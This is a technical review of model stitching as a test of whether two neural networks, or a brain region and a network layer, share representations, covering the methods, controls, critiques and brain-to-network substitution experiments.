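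Without a map, stitching would fail even between two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Researchers could instead retrain all of h, but in one of Bansal and colleagues' tests this failed to distinguish a trained donor from an untrained one. A linear probe avoids both problems but undervalues early layers, because much of their information needs further nonlinear processing before a linear readout can use it. Stitching provides that processing through h.

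### The random-network control and the two directions

To check that the stitching layer s isn't learning the task by itself, researchers repeat the procedure with an untrained donor, a network of the same design with random weights. If s could solve the task alone, it would succeed with this donor too. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the penalty for an untrained donor was high at late layers but low at early ones. An early layer of an untrained network barely transforms the picture, so a simple map can recover something the receiver can use. A low penalty at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that training gave two networks similar representations there. CKA had the same weakness, since its similarity scores were also high between the early layers of trained and untrained networks.

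Stitching A into B can succeed where stitching B into A fails, because a stitching layer cannot restore information that the donor network has discarded. For example, a network trained only to separate animals from objects may no longer distinguish cats from dogs in its late layers. Stitching it into a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, including cats and dogs, may therefore fail, while the opposite stitch would probably work. Extra activity is less of a problem, as Bansal and colleagues point out. Adding 1,000 units that carry only random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can give those units zero weight and pass on the rest.

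### What the first experiments found

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether separately trained networks have equivalent representations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids, called "Franken-CNNs", were often nearly as accurate as the original networks. This could happen even when the early layers came from a network trained on a different task. For example, some early layers of a scene-recognition network worked in AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects.

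Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks each develop their own incompatible representations or all develop roughly the same ones. They call the second possibility the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. The networks included several convolutional designs and a transformer.

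| Donor and receiver | Stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random starts | Penalty of up to 3 points | Varied, and could be 0 |
| Donor trained without labels, receiver with labels | Penalty of up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10 |
| Donor trained on more photographs | Better than the receiver's own early layers | As low as 0 |
| Donor with more units per layer | Better than the receiver's own early layers | 0.7 to 0.9 |

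The donors trained without labels had learned by self-supervision, for example by matching altered versions of the same picture, and received a simple classifier only at the end. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the differences CKA detected lay mostly in directions that don't affect classification. They also argue that the last two rows show that one representation can be better than another for the receiver's task. CKA is symmetric, so it can measure how far apart two representations are but not which is better. In the width experiment, activity from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse.

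In another experiment, some donors learned only to separate animals from objects, and others learned from data in which 10%, 50% or all of the labels were random. When the researchers stitched these donors into an ordinary ten-category network, roughly the first half of their layers worked as well as the receiver's own, except in the donor trained on entirely random labels. Early layers thus seem to depend mainly on the pictures, and later layers more on the task.

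Csiszárik and colleagues independently compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Direct matching fits the layer to reproduce the receiver's activity, without using the receiver's outputs. If A and B are the donor's and the receiver's activation matrices for the same pictures, it finds the matrix M that minimises ‖AM − B‖. The solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, so this method needs no labels or gradual training. Task-loss matching trains the stitching layer using a loss on the combined network's final outputs. The team started this training from the direct solution and used the receiver's outputs as the target. Using the correct labels instead gave very similar results.

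Task-loss matching brought a 20-layer network close to its full accuracy at most cuts. The worst result, just after the first convolution, was 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy fell sharply at several others. Another test used a larger network that predicts 40 attributes of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset. The ranges below cover cuts at nine layers and are percentages of the receiver's own accuracy.

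| Donor trained on | Direct matching | Task-loss matching |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, from a different random start | 98.7–100.0% | 99.8–100.1% |
| ImageNet | 93.5–97.7% | 97.0–99.8% |

Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would score 87.6% on the same scale, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The lowest task-loss result with an ImageNet donor, 97.0%, is about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the receiver's accuracy. The lowest direct-matching result is a little under halfway.

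Stitching and CKA also gave clearly conflicting results in the study. The researchers cut one network and stitched it to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing. They then trained the layer to keep the network's answers while lowering the CKA between the activity before and after it. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. Successful stitches between different networks of the same general type had an average CKA of 0.92, so by this score the altered activity resembled the original less than another network's activity usually did. In ordinary task-loss training, CKA also tended to fall as the stitched network's performance improved. The training was moving the donor's activity away from the receiver's normal activity, which became central to later criticism.

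*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) later applied stitching to language models, using affine maps between models of different sizes from the same family that were trained on the same data. Direct matching was enough to keep the stitched models' prediction of the next word-piece close to normal.

### Stitches between distant layers

Most of these experiments joined corresponding layers, so they couldn't show whether stitching would also succeed between layers with different functions. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues tested this in *Model Stitching* (2023) with 16 small convolutional networks, each with 10 to 18 layers and above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks, joining every block of layers in the donor to every block in the receiver. They expected each donor layer to work with one or two receiver layers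 at a similar depth.

A donor layer could be stitched successfully into almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. Activity from near the end of one network could enter near the beginning of another, go through most of the processing a second time, and still produce the right answer. Stitches from early layers into late ones did worse, and so did most stitches with untrained networks. The same pattern appeared between networks of 18 and 34 layers.

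Hernandez and colleagues offer two main explanations. Networks may keep much more detail about a picture than people assume, so that a late layer still contains what an early layer would have received. Alternatively, the stitching layer may produce activity that is unlike anything the receiver normally has at that point but still leads to the right answer. They also mention the possibility that late layers keep little except the category, and that passing it on is enough.

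In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found strong evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten copies each of a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and scored the similarity of two layers by the accuracy of the network made by stitching them together. A good similarity measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself within one network. Between copies, it should match each layer to the one in the same position, as in Kornblith and colleagues' test.

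| Method | Same network: convolutional | Same network: transformer | Two copies: convolutional | Two copies: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching by task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer. With task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since small differences determine which layer scores highest when many stitches reach almost full accuracy. But we can't learn much about any one pair of layers from a score that is near its maximum for most pairs.

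The researchers then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activity from abnormal activity. The output of task-loss stitches was mostly abnormal, and the detector could often separate it perfectly from the receiver's normal activity. This happened even in some stitches from a layer to itself, where the stitching layer initially changed nothing. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activity looked normal. Task-loss matching therefore often succeeds by finding an unusual input to which the receiver happens to give the right answer.

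### Colour in place of shape

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that use different information. They trained separate networks on four sets of images. The first, the correlated set, had handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit, so every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. The second had digits on random colours and was labelled by digit, so only shape was useful. The third also combined digits and colours at random, but was labelled by colour. The fourth had plain coloured squares with no digits.

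The stitches were trained and tested on the correlated images, as they would be by someone who didn't know that the networks had learned different things. In the results below, the cut is before the first main block of an 18-layer network, and each number is an average over five random starts.

| Network trained on | Accuracy without stitching | As donor to the shape network | As receiver from the shape network |
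|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated images | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Random colours, label is the digit (the shape network) | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Random colours, label is the colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Plain colours | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Every donor, including the one never trained on digits, raised the shape network above its own 97.8%, so by the usual standard all of these networks have compatible representations. The results also undermine the idea that a negative penalty identifies the better representation. The shape and plain-colour networks each improved when given the other's activity, so each would count as better than the other. The shape network improved even when stitched to itself, so the stitching layer was doing more than translating between two representations.

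In this first test, the stitching layer could have picked up information that the networks carried but did not use. A network that classifies by colour may still carry shape through its early layers, and a shape network may carry colour. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with no shape in the images. The receiver had learned only greyscale digits, on which it scored 99.0%. The donor had learned only plain colours, and the researchers also trained and tested the stitch on plain colours. They assigned each colour to one of the ten digits. The stitched network scored 100% at every cut.

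Smith and colleagues then removed the donor network altogether. They generated ten random points, one for each class, and surrounded each with thousands of slightly different copies. When they fed these clusters through a stitching layer into the shape network, the combined system again matched or exceeded that network's normal accuracy. They also tested a 50-layer ImageNet network, which scores 76% on photographs, using clusters for all 1,000 of its categories. Its accuracy was below 5% at the first two cuts, 97% at the third and 100% at every later one. They also joined a network for photographs to one for birdsong. At the last cut the pair reached 88%, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task.

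Some stitches failed. One network was trained on stylised pictures, in which local texture gives no clue to the category. When its activity replaced that of the ordinary ImageNet network, the stitched network reached at most 49%. The opposite stitch exceeded the stylised network's baseline at the later cuts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stylised network simply separates its categories less well. They also warn that a failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good map.

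### Why a donor that carries only the label can pass

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a donor has two units, and its activity is (1, 0) for every red picture and (0, 1) for every green one. The receiver also has two units at the cut, and its typical activity is (2, 5) for a handwritten 0 and (4, −1) for a handwritten 1. Writing activity as columns, the linear map

s = [2 4; 5 −1]

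sends (1, 0) to (2, 5) and (0, 1) to (4, −1). The receiver's frozen layers then answer "0" for red and "1" for green, although the donor's activity contains nothing about the shape of a digit.

The same construction works with more categories. If the donor has K clusters whose centres are linearly independent, an unrestricted linear map can send each centre to any point. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom, because it can't treat each position separately. But it only has to send each cluster to some pattern that h assigns to the right category, whether or not that pattern resembles the receiver's usual activity, and the detector results suggest that such patterns are often easy to find. Late layers of a classifier tend to provide the clusters, because they group pictures by category. When Smith and colleagues spread out their random clusters to make them harder to separate, accuracy fell from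 99.7% to 96.0%.

Another of their experiments shows that the original meaning of a cluster matters little for stitching. They stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a 7 had to produce the answer "8". The stitching worked well in later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer could make one stand in for the other.

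A spurious cue, such as the single pixels that Dujmović and colleagues added to their images, works the same way as a label. A donor that detects the cue gives the stitching layer a reliable cluster for each category. The test images normally come from the same collection, so they contain the cue too and the stitch passes. The mistake would show up only in images where the cue and the object indicate different categories.

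Weakening the stitching layer doesn't easily solve this problem. Smith and colleagues penalised the size of the layer's weights. With a mild penalty, stitching a colour network into a digit network still gave above 99% accuracy. Stronger penalties broke some of these stitches but also damaged stitches from the colour network to itself.

The random-network control would have shown that the task with plain-colour images was too easy for a good score to mean anything. An untrained donor also reached 100% in the digit network, because even random layers keep ten colours apart. Smith and colleagues think this result strengthens their argument, since it shows again that stitching requires only separate clusters. But it also means that their most extreme MNIST result is stronger evidence against stitching without a control than against stitching with one. The control does not explain away the ImageNet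 result, though. Bansal and colleagues found that an untrained donor failed at late layers on ImageNet, but random clusters succeeded there, even though they have no more to do with photographs than an untrained network does.

### Direct matching as a repair

Balogh and Jelasity recommend replacing task-loss matching with direct matching. This trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activity for each picture, so the layer can't reduce its loss just by finding an unusual pattern that produces the right output from h. Direct matching also rules out the random clusters, because they don't come from pictures and the receiver therefore has no activity to match. For plain colours, the target would be a greyscale digit network's activity in response to coloured squares, and there is no reason for that activity to represent ten different digits.

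The method also did well in a separate test, in which the researchers removed more and more dimensions from a layer's activity and checked whether each similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe. Across three datasets and two designs, the rank correlation with probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 for the accuracy of direct-matching stitches and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

Direct matching can be too strict, however. It minimises the total mismatch in activity, so it gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not the readout uses them. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task-loss matching kept more accuracy than direct matching at each size. The directions with the most variance were not always the ones the receiver needed. A donor that supplies everything the readout uses could therefore fail direct matching because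 it doesn't reproduce the receiver's other activity.

Stitching can also make networks that rely on different features look too similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* used a donor that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures by added coloured pixels, and a receiver that had learned from the ordinary pictures. When the researchers fitted the stitch on pictures containing both the pixels and the objects, even direct matching gave high agreement at deep layers. By those layers, both networks had sorted the pictures into the same ten groups, which a linear map could line up.

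### Invariance-aware stitching

The same paper proposes a second repair, which tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences between pictures. For each training photograph, the researchers start with random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the donor's activity at the cut is almost the same as for the photograph. The donor's later layers then receive nearly the same input from both pictures, though the pictures may look nothing alike to a person. The researchers train the stitching layer on these artificial pictures, with the receiver's own response to each picture as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

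If the donor recognises cats by a coloured pixel, an artificial picture needs only that pixel for the donor to treat it as a cat, and the rest can remain noise. The receiver recognises cats by other features, so its response to this picture is not a useful target for "cat". A stitching layer trained on such pictures learns the wrong connection and fails on real photographs. If the donor and the receiver rely on similar features, the artificial picture should contain enough of them for both networks to treat it like the original.

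The results on CIFAR-10 fit this reasoning. The researchers compared four donors: the receiver itself, a copy from another random start, a network with self-supervised training, and the pixel network. They scored how closely the stitched network's probabilities for the ten categories matched the receiver's. In ordinary stitching, all four scored highly at deep layers. In the new version, the scores fell more steeply the more the donor's training differed from the receiver's, and the pixel network's score dropped to chance. This happened only when the receiver's responses were the training target. The pixel network still passed when the correct labels were the target, which showed that its responses to the artificial pictures still carried information about the categories.

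A second experiment tested whether stitching layers exploit a cue that neither network had learned. The researchers added informative pixels only when fitting the stitch, then compared agreement on pictures with the right pixels and on pictures with pixels swapped between categories. Ordinary stitches relied on the new cue whichever target they used. The invariance-aware version relied on it much less, often almost not at all. Ordinary stitching had earlier suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (pictures with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes) were similar to non-resistant networks. The invariance-aware version found clear differences between the two groups, and the resistant networks were most similar to one another.

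This repair takes a lot of computation, because every training picture needs its own 200-step search, and a new cut or donor requires another set of searches. It also rules out the usual random cropping and flipping of training pictures, since an altered picture might no longer produce the same activity in the donor. The results also depended on the training target. When the target was the receiver's final answers, one large vision transformer failed even when stitched to itself, and some stitches still exploited the new pixels. Agreement was generally lower when the target was direct matching. A compromise that matches the receiver's activity at the cut and at several later layers did better in convolutional networks, but no version was best for every design. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the paper acknowledges that there is no independent standard of functional similarity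 to judge the method by.

### What a good stitch still supports

Stitching can still support a more modest claim. *KLAS*, which uses stitching to build networks that trade accuracy against speed, says that high functional similarity implies the donor has enough task-relevant information for the receiver, even if their geometries differ. This may be all that matters to an engineer who wants to reuse part of a network. The claim applies to one task, one set of pictures and one kind of stitching layer, and it doesn't require the two networks to use the same features. Because it also covers only one direction, Almudévar and Ortega require a good stitch each way.

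A low penalty is not enough to support the stronger conclusion, that two networks have learned the same features, because untrained donors can pass at early layers and random clusters can pass at late ones. On the ImageNet network, clusters passed from the third of six cuts onwards, so a low penalty is informative at only a few cuts, if any. Comparisons between donors are more useful. Bansal and colleagues found that donors trained on few photographs did about as well as those trained on more at early layers, but much worse in the middle of the network. The success of random clusters can't explain why more data helps the middle layers in particular. The original results for networks with different random starts also remain plausible evidence of similar features. Those networks had the same design and the same kind of data, and in the later invariance-aware tests such pairs kept more of their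 agreement than networks that relied on different cues.

Failed stitches may be more informative than successful ones. Balogh and Jelasity say that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are dissimilar, because it is so permissive that few compatible pairs should fail. This holds only if the stitching layer was trained well enough. Csiszárik and colleagues compared 50 random starting points for the layer with 50 based on the direct-matching solution, and found that training from random starts sometimes got stuck at poor accuracy. A single failure from a random start is therefore weak evidence of dissimilarity, much weaker than repeated failures from good starting points.

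Stitching can also help locate a difference between two networks. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of base language models to the upper layers of further-trained versions, and vice versa, to find where the further training changes how the models judge texts. Every combination produced fluent text, and cuts at the very bottom or top reproduced one of the original models, as they should. Transplanting the early layers of one version into the other was enough to carry the difference over. The paper notes that this does not prove the early layers compute the difference, because they may only supply something that the later layers turn into a different judgement.

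## Can brain activity stand in for a model's own?

A brain can also be the donor in a stitching experiment. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used existing recordings of people and monkeys looking at pictures. They translated the activity of one brain region into input for one layer of an image classifier and let the remaining layers identify the object. They reasoned that if a layer corresponds to a brain region, the region's activity should work in the layer's place. For example, a monkey's response to a picture of a car should make the classifier output "car", even though the classifier never receives the picture.

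### How the substitution worked

The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of trained weights. As before, f is the layers up to the cut and h is the layers after it. The recorded response to picture x is r(x), with one number per voxel or electrode. Sexton and Love fitted a matrix W on seven eighths of the pictures so that W r(x) came as close as possible to f(x), the layer's own activity for the same picture. For each remaining picture, they replaced the layer's activity with W r(x) and recorded the classifier's answer, h(W r(x)). They repeated this with each eighth held out in turn, so that every picture was tested.

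This is direct matching. Sexton and Love also tried task-loss matching, which uses the correct names as the target. The pattern across layers was similar but accuracy was lower, perhaps because there were too few pictures per category to fit W well.

| Recordings | Donors | Regions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Object Decoding (fMRI) | Five people | V1 to V4, and areas that respond to objects, faces and places | 1,200 photographs, eight from each of 150 categories |
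| BOLD5000 (fMRI) | Three people | Early visual cortex, and areas that respond to objects and scenes | 1,916 photographs, two from each of 958 categories |
| Electrode recordings | Two macaques | V4 and IT | 3,200 greyscale images of 64 objects on unrelated backgrounds |

The monkey recordings came from the same electrodes that Brain-Score used. The people in the scanner saw each photograph only once, so averaging could not reduce the noise. The first layer of the VGG-16 that Sexton and Love trained has 262,144 units, and one participant's V1 supplied 1,004 voxels, so they had to fit about 263 million weights in W using 1,050 photographs.

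For the two fMRI datasets, the score was the area under the curve (AUC). For two categories, such as cars and dogs, the AUC is the proportion of car–dog photograph pairs in which the classifier gives the car photograph the higher probability of being a car. The final score averages this over all pairs of categories. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC is more lenient than ordinary accuracy because, with 958 categories, a classifier could score well above 0.5 and still hardly ever rank the correct category first.

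The monkeys' pictures did not fit VGG-16's categories well, so Sexton and Love compared two sets of answers instead. Let p be the probabilities that VGG-16 assigns to its categories when it receives the picture, and q the probabilities when it receives the monkeys' activity. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k), summed over the categories k.

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and lower values mean a better substitution. Suppose there are only two categories and the picture gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the brain activity gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.10 (using natural logarithms), and if it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.22. Unlike AUC, the measure has no fixed chance level, so it is mainly useful for comparing regions and layers.

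### Every region drove the late layers best

In both fMRI datasets, VGG-16 performed better than chance when driven by brain activity from regions throughout the visual system. For every region, including V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, performance was best at the later layers. In the monkeys, activity from both V4 and IT brought VGG-16 closest to its normal answers at later layers.

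Earlier studies had found a different pattern, in which early regions match early layers and late regions match late ones. Sexton and Love also found that pattern when they applied Brain-Score's method to the same monkey recordings. They explain the disagreement by distinguishing shared variance from task-relevant variance. Shared variance is all the variation that a region and a layer have in common. Task-relevant variance is the part that can change the decision, in this experiment VGG-16's choice of category.

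The same brain region can match different layers on the two tests. Suppose 95% of the variance in V4's responses follows edges and textures, and 5% follows the kind of object. Linear predictivity matches V4 to an early layer that carries edges and textures, because that layer can predict most of V4's activity, while a late layer that carries mainly the kind of object can predict only a little. Substitution can instead match V4 to the late layer, because the readout after it needs only the object signal. W can amplify that signal even if it is small, provided it stands out from the noise. The readout after the early layer needs detailed edges at every position in the picture, which V4's 88 electrodes are unlikely to supply.

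Brain-Score's method predicts the monkey neurons from a layer, whereas the substitution predicts a layer from the neurons. This difference in direction could also explain some of the disagreement between the two analyses. One way to check would be to score how well W r(x) matches f(x) before the later layers process it.

Sexton and Love also trained three standard classifiers to predict categories directly from the voxels, and all three performed near chance. An earlier version of the work, *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing* (2021), attributes this to the small number of photographs in each category. Small categories are less of a problem for fitting W because every photograph supplies thousands of target activations, whatever its category.

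W even worked for categories that were missing from the fit. Using BOLD5000 and a cut at the eleventh layer, Sexton and Love fitted W on 957 categories, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every category. Performance was as good as before, and better for the object area, which they attribute to the larger number of photographs in each fit. W would have failed on new categories if the donor carried only arbitrary labels, because the fit would contain no information about where to map a new label. The brain activity must therefore have varied with the layer's activity in ways that extended to new categories. But W could work for horses even if the region didn't recognise them. Photographs of horses share grass, brown patches and four-legged outlines with photographs of other animals, and those features alone could be enough for W to produce roughly the right layer activity.

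### Feedback from later regions

Sexton and Love suggest that early regions get their category information from later ones. Activity passes forward from V4 to IT, which identifies the object. Long-range connections then carry the category information back to V4, where it mixes with a much larger amount of activity about edges and textures.

They tested this on the monkey recordings, which can separate events a few milliseconds apart. They counted spikes in 10-millisecond bins and calculated the KL divergence for each bin. Activity from both regions could drive VGG-16 appropriately starting about 70 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

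They then used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. One regression predicts V4's next value from V4's own past values, and a second adds IT's past values. If the second predicts V4 better, IT "Granger-causes" V4. The same procedure tests the other direction. In the spike counts, V4 Granger-caused IT at first. In the KL divergences, which reflect the information VGG-16 can use, IT Granger-caused V4 at first. In both analyses, each area later Granger-caused the other.

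The feedback hypothesis predicts this order, but Granger causality doesn't establish that one region acts on another. A third region that sends the same signal to IT and then to V4 could produce the same result. IT also had almost twice as many recording sites, which may have made its category information detectable sooner. The timing evidence doesn't cover V1, which appeared only in the fMRI data. The fMRI signal develops over seconds, so feedback had ample time to reach V1, but the scanner couldn't separate its effect from V1's first response.

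Feedback might also reach V4 without being necessary for recognition. Grujičić (2024) points out in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that people can recognise objects in about 350 milliseconds, which limits how much feedback can contribute.

### Correspondence or decodable information

The results are good evidence that recordings from many visual regions contain information that VGG-16's late layers can use to identify objects. Sexton and Love also conclude that every region corresponds best to the late layers. This stronger claim is harder to support, because late layers may be easier to drive with poor data. They contain fewer units, and their readout needs less detail about the picture.

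Sexton and Love anticipate this objection and reply that any claim of correspondence requires good data. Nobody should say, for example, that a single noisy neuron corresponds to an early layer, because one neuron can't carry all the layer's information. They add that an early layer's having more units is not a problem in itself, since each unit has its own regression from the brain data. The first reply is reasonable as a point about recordings, but a recording of V1 contains far less information than V1 itself, so poor performance at early layers doesn't show that V1's full activity would fail there.

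Errors from an early substitution might also grow as they pass through the remaining layers. To test this, Sexton and Love added random noise to one layer at a time, with a spread four times that of each unit's normal activity, and measured the error at the last convolutional layer. Noise in the layer just before it caused much more error than noise in earlier layers, so VGG-16 seems to remove noise as processing continues. However, independent noise tends to cancel out when a later unit adds up many inputs. Errors in W r(x) may not cancel, because every unit's value comes from the same voxels and a bad reading in one voxel can shift thousands of units together.

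Their best reply is a control experiment with the pictures themselves as the donor. They compressed each picture's pixels to 1,200 numbers, fitted W as before, and found that these numbers drove the earliest layers best. The method is therefore not biased toward late layers when the data are good. But pixels contain no measurement noise and have not been blurred into voxels. A stricter control would be to take VGG-16's own early-layer activity, make it as coarse and noisy as a recording of V1, and substitute that. If this degraded activity also drove the late layers best, the V1 result could come from the limits of fMRI.

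The category information might also come from other parts of the picture. If aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, a brain region that responds to large plain areas can help VGG-16 recognise aeroplanes without representing them. The images shown to the monkeys reduce this problem because their backgrounds were unrelated to the objects. But the target in those experiments was VGG-16's own outputs, which the backgrounds may also have influenced.

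Later studies suggest that the choice of network and pictures affects which layer matches which region. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang (2024) predicted fMRI responses from networks with the same architecture but different training. CLIP's intermediate layers lined up with the visual hierarchy, while networks trained to classify labelled pictures, as VGG-16 was, departed from it in unexpected ways. Sexton and Love tested only VGG-16, so part of their result may depend on that type of network.

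Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, found that ordinary photographs produce nearly the same similarity table in different layers of a network, so it is hard to match a brain region to one layer. They designed 16 abstract images to make the tables of 12 layers as different as possible, and showed them to 30 people in a scanner. With these images, most layers matched limited areas of the brain, and those areas overlapped less than they did with photographs. This was a correlation study, but images designed in this way could also make a substitution more informative, although fitting W would take many more than 16.

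*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) studied networks that turn brain recordings into speech. The recordings came from electrodes implanted in the brains of people who spoke sentences aloud, mimed them or imagined saying them. The researchers took a decoder's internal activity for one of these conditions, inserted it while the decoder was processing another, and measured the effect on the decoded speech. This tests whether the decoder treats the three kinds of speech alike. But the decoder had learned from brain recordings, whereas VGG-16 had learned only from pictures, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network developed a code compatible with the brain's without learning from brain recordings.

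### Information the brain contains and information it uses

Even a perfect substitution into VGG-16 would not show that the brain uses the information in the same way. In Sexton and Love's experiment, "task-relevant" variance means variance relevant to VGG-16's task, whereas the people in the scanner were watching for repeated pictures or rating how much they liked them, and the monkeys were just looking.

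In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish a representation that only encodes information from a "Representation" that the system uses. In their example, researchers can also decode houses, chairs and other objects from the activity of face-selective neurons, but if that activity doesn't help the brain recognise those objects, it isn't a Representation of them. Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a neural response that is sensitive to a feature from one that is functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream.

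This distinction affects how to interpret one of Sexton and Love's findings. Activity from the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, drove VGG-16's recognition of other objects about as well as activity from the object area did. Sexton and Love suggest that their approach may help settle a long debate about the face area's role in object recognition. On Prince and colleagues' definition, however, the finding shows only that the face area encodes information about objects and that VGG-16 can use it. Researchers could test whether the brain uses it by temporarily disrupting the face area and checking whether people become worse at recognising objects such as chairs.

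Prince and colleagues also show that two fits made under different assumptions can predict brain responses about equally well while giving the most weight to different units. They predicted the average response of one person's right face area from a layer of AlexNet, first using ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, and then using a method that allowed only positive weights and favoured using few units. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new photographs about equally well. They then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights in each fit and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of its 1,000 categories. The two sets of losses correlated at only 0.149. Several of the categories most impaired by silencing units from the positive-weight fit had pictures containing faces, such as "trombone" and "balance beam", while silencing units from the other fit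 most impaired categories such as "container ship".

The target was a single number per photograph, so it's not surprising that different combinations of units could predict it. The experiment also silenced AlexNet's units rather than neurons, so it can't settle which fit describes the brain correctly. But the two fits predict that damage to the face area would make different objects hard to recognise, and researchers could test this in patients.

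### Images designed with a model to drive neurons

Researchers have also used models to change brain activity. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images to produce chosen responses in macaque V4. They first fitted a linear map from a network's units to each recorded V4 site. They then used an algorithm to adjust each image until the model predicted the response they wanted, and showed the images to the monkeys. They designed some images to push one site beyond its highest natural response, and others to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The images predictably pushed sites beyond their natural range. They also gave the researchers more control over groups of sites than had been achieved before, though that control was imperfect.

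Other experiments support the method. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers synthesised varied images to strongly excite chosen neurons in mice. For comparison, they randomly altered each neuron's most exciting image. These altered images were closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images, but they produced only 55% as much activity. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used a similar approach in people, and the images reliably activated the targeted brain regions.

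These are demanding tests of linear predictivity, because the model has to predict responses to images unlike those used in the fit, but they don't test substitution. The brain produces the V4 activity itself, by processing an image seen through the eyes. Nothing transfers the model's activity into V4, so the experiments can't show whether later regions could use it. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain*, add that Bashivan and colleagues traced the path from image to V4 but not from V4 to behaviour. Grujičić and Illari also question whether pushing neurons beyond their normal range shows how V4 normally works.

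Grujičić and Illari consider Sexton and Love's substitution about the most direct current test of whether a layer and a brain region perform the same operation. But they object that it conflicts with the work of Bashivan and colleagues. Both studies combine a linear map with an intervention, but Bashivan and colleagues match V4 to an intermediate stage of the network, while Sexton and Love match it to the late layers. To explain how the brain recognises objects, researchers must identify which part performs which operation. If reasonable methods place the same operation in different parts, the evidence doesn't determine the explanation, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Grujičić and Illari recommend building networks around explicit hypotheses about which layer stands for which region, so that researchers can't choose the match afterwards.

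The objection is convincing against a claim that V4 *is* a late layer, or that it is an intermediate one. It is weaker against the claims about what information V4 carries, because those claims are compatible. V4 neurons could respond mostly to the features of an intermediate layer and still carry a small category signal that a late layer can use, as Sexton and Love's feedback hypothesis describes.

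### Writing model activity into a brain

A full reverse substitution would make the model the donor and the brain the receiver. Researchers would record a layer's response to a picture, translate it into a pattern of neural activity, and write that pattern into the matching region of an animal's brain while the animal looked at a blank screen or an unrelated picture. If the animal then chose the object in the model's picture, that would show that its later brain regions can use the translated activity. The researchers would also have to test categories left out of the fitting, to rule out a translation that only passes on labels.

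Today's implants can't write such a pattern. A standard array has 64 or 96 electrodes, and the current from each one spreads to many neurons. Researchers would also have to suppress the region's own activity, or the model's pattern would add to it instead of replacing it.

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction with two macaques that had electrode arrays in IT. They used networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, so that a simulated current affects nearby units more than distant ones. For each monkey, they positioned a simulated array on this sheet so that its responses to a set of pictures matched those of the real array. They then simulated stimulation at different sites to predict which combinations of electrode and pictures would change the monkey's choices most. In the real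 experiment, each monkey saw a picture and chose between two alternatives, with or without a current through the selected electrode.

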